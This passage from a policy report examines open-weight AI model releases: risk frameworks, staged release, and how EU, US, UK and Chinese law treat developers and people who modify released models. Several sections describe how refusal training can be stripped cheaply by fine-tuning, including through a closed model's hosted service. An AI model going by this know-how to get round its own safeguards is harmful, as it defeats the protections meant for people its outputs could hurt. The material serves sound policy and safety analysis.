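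Open weights keep confidential data private and let people with unreliable internet connections use a model offline. Tse and colleagues add that open weights lower the barriers for new competitors and help poorer countries take part in AI development, which keeps a few companies from holding all the power.

Open weights can help with defense too. A security team can adapt a model to its own systems, use it to look for flaws and keep working if an outside provider cuts off access. This argument is stronger for software than for biology, because a defender who finds a software flaw can often fix it quickly, whereas developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer.

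Supporters of release can combine these benefits with the marginal-risk test and argue that, when comparable weights are already public, a developer that withholds its own model certainly deprives honest users of them but does little to hinder criminals.

### The case for caution

A developer can't take back weights after publishing them, so waiting is valuable whenever new evidence might change the decision. A developer who wrongly withholds a safe model can correct the mistake by publishing the weights later, but one who wrongly releases a dangerous model can't correct it. People lose some benefits while a safe model is withheld, though they may get many of them through a hosted version.

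Evidence of safety is also hard to get. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That month, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that its newest public model would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. That model was closed, so Anthropic could still monitor its use. By December, the best open-weight models beat a later Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, on every test in Amazon's comparison. Those tests didn't measure knowledge of weapons, but they suggest that open-weight developers will soon face the same uncertainty, if they don't already, without the same control over how their models are used.

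The benefits for defense are also uncertain. Zhang points out that an attacker needs only one successful exploit while a defender has to guard against all of them, and that defenders can't fully trust unreliable AI tools in their most important systems. An early poll of experts suggested that AI may favor attackers, at least in the short term.

How much these arguments weigh against release depends mainly on the model's capability. If a model still fails at dangerous tasks after strong tampering, the benefits of release should usually outweigh the risks. If an ordinary criminal could use the modified model to cause mass casualties, it is hard to see how research access or lower prices could make up for that. The decision is harder for models between these extremes, when the tests are inconclusive and other developers may soon release a similar model.

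### Lower limits for open weights

In the framework by Concordia AI and Z.AI, Tse and colleagues set more cautious limits for open-weight models than for closed ones. They argue that a level of capability that is acceptable in a hosted model may be too dangerous to release openly. They would assess a hosted model as a whole service, including its refusals and monitoring, but would assess an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced person could get out of it through fine-tuning.

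A modified open-weight model may be unacceptable even if it does only about as well as an acceptable closed model, because the limit T defined above should be lower for open weights. In its argument about gpt-oss, OpenAI therefore needed a further reason to think that abilities similar to o3's were safe in a model that nobody could monitor.

The framework sets limits by weighing four things together: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the harm. A model then falls into one of three zones:

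| Zone | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even after harmful modification | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further measures | Restrict access or release in stages |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend the release |

The yellow zone is the most difficult for an open-weight developer, because identity checks and request filters aren't part of the released weights. Tse and colleagues also warn that estimates of the remaining risk are more uncertain for open-weight models, because those estimates depend on how long safety training survives.

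The framework considers a model's size when assessing who might misuse it. The largest models need expensive hardware, so mostly well-resourced groups can modify them directly. Thinking Machines Lab's first open-weight model, for example, has 975 billion weights, according to the company's *Inkling* (2026). Even compressed to four bits per weight, they would take up about 490 gigabytes, more than six times the memory of the single processor that can run gpt-oss-120b. But size is a temporary barrier, since hardware gets cheaper and people can rent it. A group that removes the safeguards can also offer the modified model to others as an online service.

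The framework's main weakness is that it leaves a lot to judgment. It gives no formula for combining the four considerations, so two developers could reasonably put the same model in different zones. Considering society's resilience also creates a problem, because a country with strong defenses may be able to tolerate a model that would be dangerous in a less prepared one, and the weights will reach both. A cautious developer would have to set the limit for the less prepared country.

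The framework also recommends lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier. This saves effort on harmless releases, but a model well below the frontier can still be dangerous if the frontier has advanced far enough. Tse and colleagues partly address this by asking developers to review periodically whether successive releases have together changed the acceptable level of risk. They also recommend new tests whenever a developer makes an important change to a model's data, training, tools or form of release.

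### Releasing a model in stages

A developer that is unsure about a model can release it in stages and decide later whether to publish the weights. The developer first gives access to a small group, then to more people through a hosted service, and publishes the weights only if the earlier stages go well. Along the way, it can watch for unexpected uses and improve its safeguards, while defenders get time to prepare.

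Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, selected security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access, including through an API, and published the full weights after completing its safety evaluations. This was a change from GLM-4.5 a year earlier, whose technical report mentioned none of the five measures in Casper and colleagues' survey.

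Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) proposes a similar approach, in which a developer repeatedly chooses the most open option that the evidence supports. It considers whether the outside world is ready as well as whether the model is safe. Readiness is a useful addition because a model that would be dangerous to release this month may be acceptable once software companies have used it to find and fix the most serious flaws in their products.

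Staging is less useful for observing attackers. Someone who plans to misuse a model has little reason to do so on the developer's servers if the weights will be public in a few weeks. A trial period without observed misuse is therefore weak evidence that nobody will misuse the released model, and the developer still needs to run its own attacks on the model. Staging also achieves little if the developer has promised a release date and won't postpone it when the results are bad.

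Some methods would let users run part of a model without receiving all of it. A developer could keep some layers on its own servers and let users run the rest. This slows the model down because the two parts must constantly exchange data. Casper and colleagues also say that nobody yet knows how easily an attacker could reconstruct the missing layers. Another method encrypts the weights so that the model works only with inputs that the developer has prepared. Existing systems can handle models with tens of millions of weights, over a thousand times fewer than gpt-oss-120b has. A third method ties the model to specific secure hardware, which many smaller users could not afford.

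## What do laws and regulators require of open-weight developers and those who modify their models?

Developers of the largest models have the heaviest legal duties, while a person who removes a released model's refusals usually has none under the same rules. None of the laws described here bans open weights as such. The European Union has the most detailed rules, and its regulator has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Laws against particular uses, especially making sexual images of children, apply more directly to people who modify or use models.

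### The EU's exemption for open-source models

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties concerning AI models on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. This applies even if the model is free or the provider is based outside the EU. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

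Providers of such models must keep technical documentation for regulators, give separate documentation to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Providers of open-source models are exempt from both documentation requirements and don't need a representative. The Commission reasons that publishing the weights, along with information about the model's architecture and use, already makes a model fairly transparent. The copyright and training-data duties still apply, because weights reveal little about what a developer trained on.

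Many open-weight models don't qualify for the exemption, which requires a license that lets anyone obtain, use, change and pass on the model without paying. Research-only licenses don't qualify, nor do licenses that require a separate agreement once a product has a certain number of users. A developer can keep the exemption while prohibiting uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, provided the restriction is proportionate.

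A model with "systemic risk" loses the exemption altogether. The AI Act presumes this status for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can also designate a smaller model whose capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced ones. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. It must then test the model, including with adversarial tests, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Losing the exemption makes sense because the exemption is justified by transparency, and letting outsiders inspect a model's weights does not make the model less capable of causing harm.

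OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b probably falls below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Its training took 2.1 million hours on H100 processors, each of which can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision commonly used for training. Even running at full speed throughout, they would have performed only about 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations, though other work, such as generating training data, can add to the official count. Unless the Commission designates the model, the EU's duty to run adversarial tests may therefore not apply to it, even though OpenAI chose to run such tests before release.

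### What the code of practice says about removable safeguards

Providers can show that they meet these duties by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, or by other means that the Commission finds adequate. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. It calls on developers to make safeguards sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks, and to take their release strategy into account.

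Refusal training alone could hardly meet that standard in an open-weight model, since fine-tuning on ten examples can undo it. But the code does not specify how large an attack, in training steps or dollars, a safeguard must withstand. A developer could argue that its model is safe enough even without refusals, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, or that it has filtered the dangerous material out of the training data. Whether that argument succeeded would depend on how hard the developer had tried to draw dangerous behavior out of its own model.

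The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and order a provider to take it off the market, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. On August 24 the office sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

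An order to withdraw a model does not affect copies people have already downloaded, so enforcement for open-weight models is most useful before release.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

The AI Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider. The European Commission's guidelines say that a modifier should become a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

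A common estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 · N · D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. If a modifier trains all the weights of the same model on D′ tokens, the factor 6 · N cancels out, and the test becomes

D′ > D / 3

A hypothetical model with 100 billion weights, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. It would therefore be presumed to have systemic risk, and a modifier would become a provider only after using more than 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The table compares that limit with two smaller jobs. One trains on 300 million tokens, as O'Brien and colleagues did when they tried to reteach a model biology that had been filtered from its training data. The other removes refusals by training on 100 examples of 500 tokens each, repeated five times.

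| Modification | Tokens | Operations | How far below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one-third limit | 6.7 trillion | 4 × 10²⁴ | – |
| Reteaching a subject | 300 million | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 22,000 times |
| Removing refusals | 250,000 | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ | 27 million times |

A third of gpt-oss-120b's training time is 700,000 processor-hours, which would cost $1.4 million at two dollars an hour. Removing refusals cost under $2.50 in *Badllama 3*. A well-funded group could afford to exceed the one-third limit, but it would not need to do so to remove refusals.

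Modifiers who can't find out or estimate how much compute the original training took should use a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't. Even the lower threshold, about 3.3 × 10²² operations, is far more compute than anyone needs to remove refusals.

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, calls this a regulatory blind spot, because the most dangerous modifications take almost no computing power. That is a fair criticism of compute as a measure of danger. The European Commission's underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model, and removing the refusals from a very capable model could greatly change its systemic risk. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the law. But the Commission tells modifiers that they become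 providers only in exceptional cases, when they pass the one-third limit, so someone who uploads an unrestricted model has little reason to expect to be treated as a provider.

Lowering the limit might not achieve much. A modifier who becomes a provider has basic duties, such as documenting the new training data, that cover only the modification. Requiring such documents from thousands of hobbyists would burden harmless projects without stopping anyone from removing refusals. If the original model has systemic risk, the modified version inherits that status, and the modifier must also notify the Commission and manage the risks.

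The guidelines do suggest who should be responsible for modifications that take little compute. The Commission explains that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how a modification above the one-third limit would change a model's systemic risk, but it can foresee that someone might remove refusals with a hundred examples. The original developer of a model with systemic risk should therefore consider this in its risk assessment, which fits the code's reference to fine-tuning attacks. For a smaller model, neither the developer nor the modifier has to assess that risk.

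### A ban based on purpose and safeguards

Since December 2, 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual and intimate images of real people without their consent (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban applies to some of those who modify models, regardless of how much computing power they use. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the new law.

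The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official wording, which bars providers from marketing a system intended to produce such material. It also bars them from marketing a system that produces the material as a foreseeable and repeatable result "without requiring significant technical modification", unless they have put reasonable and adequate safeguards in place. Someone who fine-tunes an image generator to undress people and then sells it is therefore marketing a prohibited system, however short the training was.

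The ban's effect on developers of general-purpose image generators depends largely on what counts as a significant modification. Li and colleagues found that even teaching a generator to draw a particular dog can weaken an erasure of nudity. If regulators consider such customization insignificant, a developer may need an erasure that survives it. If they consider it significant, the ban would cover the generator as released but not necessarily what users can easily turn it into. The guidelines on the ban are an obvious place to settle this question, and a draft is open for public comment until January 8, 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

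The explanatory text at the start of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists data cleaning and refusal training among the possible safeguards. Under this text, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the chance of it. This standard is demanding for a hosted service but may be easier to meet for open weights, because no known method of erasure withstands deliberate retraining, and a developer could use the best available method knowing that it won't last. When people get around a safeguard, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it distributed the system, and the text specifically mentions open-source releases. For open weights, that may mean little more than publishing a corrected version.

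It is also unclear how the ban applies to weights published on their own. The ban covers AI systems, and the AI Act treats a model as something that usually becomes part of a system. A finished app clearly counts as a system, but a file of weights without an interface may not.

The ban on use also has a gap, because it applies to deployers, and the AI Act's definition of a deployer leaves out people who use AI for personal, nonprofessional purposes. Making abusive images at home is therefore mainly a matter for criminal law, which the new ban leaves in place. Researchers can still test whether a system produces child sexual abuse material where national law gives them a defense.

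### The United States

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, recommended against restricting the open-weight models then available. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, proposed that the government collect evidence about the risks and prepare to act if they grew. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the report in January 2025. His administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, went further than the NTIA by encouraging open-weight models.

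Federal policy has since become less clear. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement, but within weeks the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two closed models, which it later allowed back.

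An open-weight developer could take part in early testing as easily as any other, by handing over its model before publishing the weights. Such testing would be especially valuable for open weights because the decision to publish cannot be reversed afterward. But The Information reported that in early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so it is unclear whether the framework covers open-weight models in practice, or whether the government's testers remove a model's safeguards before judging it. The framework is voluntary, so it does not by itself oblige an open-weight developer to do anything.

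California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. They must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law doesn't exempt open-weight models, but it mainly requires developers to disclose what they do and doesn't set a standard for how long a safeguard must last.

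California's law has the same gap as the EU guideline. A person who removes refusals from a large model does not become a frontier developer, because the law counts only the developer's own computing power. Fine-tuning counts toward the total, but only an enormous amount would make that person a frontier developer.

New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days under California's law. OpenAI (2026) has published a single governance framework that covers both the California law and the EU's code of practice, so rules in one place may influence how a company prepares releases elsewhere. That influence is weaker on developers that are too small for these laws to cover or that do no business where they apply.

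### The United Kingdom

The UK government took a narrower approach in the Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025. The bill included an offense of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to produce child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The offense depends on what someone made or adapted the tool to do, so a small LoRA file trained on abuse images could qualify, but a general image generator would not just because someone could misuse it.

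This design avoids the problem with compute thresholds. It covers people who modify a model and people who keep or pass on the modified model, without requiring proof that they used it to make a particular image. But it doesn't cover a developer whose general-purpose model was easy to adapt, and it applies to only one kind of harm.

Laws this strict can also hinder safety work. A developer that tests whether its model can produce abuse imagery might commit a crime. In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment that would let it authorize AI developers and child-protection organizations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to run these tests, though it would not require them to. Authorized testers could then check, before an open-weight model is released, whether an erasure works and survives further training.

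### China

China's most specific advice on open-source models comes from TC260, the national committee that sets cybersecurity standards. It released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, and version 3.0 a year later. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* attributes version 2.0 partly to lightweight open-source models, which made AI easier for more people to use.

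As Tse and colleagues describe it, the framework recommends that model providers and open-source communities develop shared rules. It also recommends that they tell people who download a model about its risks, the downloader's security responsibilities, and which uses are prohibited. Clear warnings could help a company avoid weakening a safeguard by accident, but they offer little protection against someone who intends to remove it.

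China has also had binding rules for generative AI since 2023, but they apply to companies that offer a service to the public. A company that downloads an open-weight model and builds a public chatbot on it has to comply, while an organization that only develops a model is largely exempt. With open weights, the duty therefore often falls on someone other than the developer.

### Developer, modifier, host and user

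These laws apply at different points between a model's training and its misuse. The table lists the main options, including some that no government has yet adopted.

| Who | What a law can require or punish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Testing, data filtering, safeguards, delayed release | Has no control over copies after release |
| Modifier | Documentation of large changes, punishment for making illegal tools | May be anonymous or in another country |
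| Host | Removal of models, identity checks, reporting | Copies move to other sites or private groups |
| User | Punishment for illegal use | Usually comes after the harm, and private use is hard to detect |

The original developer is the easiest to find and the only one who can decide not to release the model. It also has the money and skill to run serious tests. But it can't supervise what others do later, and a law that held developers responsible for every misuse would probably end most open releases, including harmless ones.

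Platforms that host models have more practical control than their legal position suggests. Under the Commission's guidelines, the provider of a model in a public repository is whoever uploaded it, not the repository. Tse and colleagues consider platforms the natural place for controls after release, such as identity checks, because the developer no longer controls access to the model. They also note that people often upload modified versions without the original license's restrictions on use. A law could require platforms to keep those terms attached to every copy, which would at least make it harder for later users to claim they didn't know about them.

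Civil liability may give commercial modifiers another reason to be careful. Gomes points to the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, under which software counts as a product and a company that substantially modifies a product can be liable as its manufacturer. The directive applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it could affect a company that sells a carelessly modified model but probably not a hobbyist who gives one away. An injured person would have to show that the model was defective and caused the damage, which may be difficult if the evidence is on someone else's computer.

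Suppose a developer publishes a model with ordinary refusal training, a stranger removes that training, a platform hosts the result and a criminal uses it. The criminal is clearly responsible, but Tse and colleagues say it isn't yet settled who else is responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes.

### Would restricting release miss the target?

Governments could go further and forbid developers to publish the weights of certain models. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that this would address only part of the problem, because Qi and colleagues cheaply removed the refusals from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service.

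The experiment shows that keeping weights private is not enough to make a model safe, because a host's screening can fail. Tse and colleagues also acknowledge that hosted fine-tuning can override a model's safeguards.

But the modified GPT-3.5 Turbo stayed on OpenAI's computers, where the company could monitor its use, close the account and delete the model. OpenAI could also improve its screening for later customers or stop offering fine-tuning. Besides inspecting the training data, a host can send harmful requests to each fine-tuned model before letting the customer use it, and a model that answers most of them should be easy to spot. With open weights, anyone who removes the safeguards can publish the modified model, and others can keep copies permanently.

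The fine-tuning result is therefore better evidence for regulating hosted fine-tuning as well as release. It doesn't show that restricting release is misdirected. Gomes partly accepts this, conceding that access limits can reduce real risks in some cases, especially when a model has extreme capabilities. Gomes's narrower claim is that restrictions may push people toward less visible alternatives unless governments also offer supervised access.

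That claim is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Gomes cites the smuggling of at least $160 million worth of restricted AI chips, and a survey in which 69% of organizations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These examples show that people evade restrictions, but not what happens when a developer keeps a model's weights private. An employee who uses a public chatbot against company policy is still using a service that its owner can monitor.

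Gomes is more convincing about the harm a ban would do. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centers, and only 30 of those offer the processors that AI needs. For much of the world, downloading a finished model is one of the few ways to use advanced AI without depending on a foreign company. A ban would take that option away from hospitals and schools as well as from criminals. It would do little about models that are already public, and developers in other countries could keep publishing new ones. Gomes compares a ban to the failed attempt in the 1990s to stop the export of strong encryption, which was also easy to copy.

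As an alternative, Gomes proposes building controls into AI chips so that governments could verify how people use them. One proposed rule would require a signed record of every training run above a certain amount of computing power. A run that removes a model's refusals could easily fall below that limit, which is the same weakness Gomes criticizes in the EU guideline. Gomes would also limit computing on chips outside this system, but older chips would remain in use for years, and removing refusals can take less than an hour on hardware people already own.

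The argument for legally restricting a model is strongest when modified versions of it would clearly be more dangerous than anything people can already download, and much weaker when the model adds little to what is already public.
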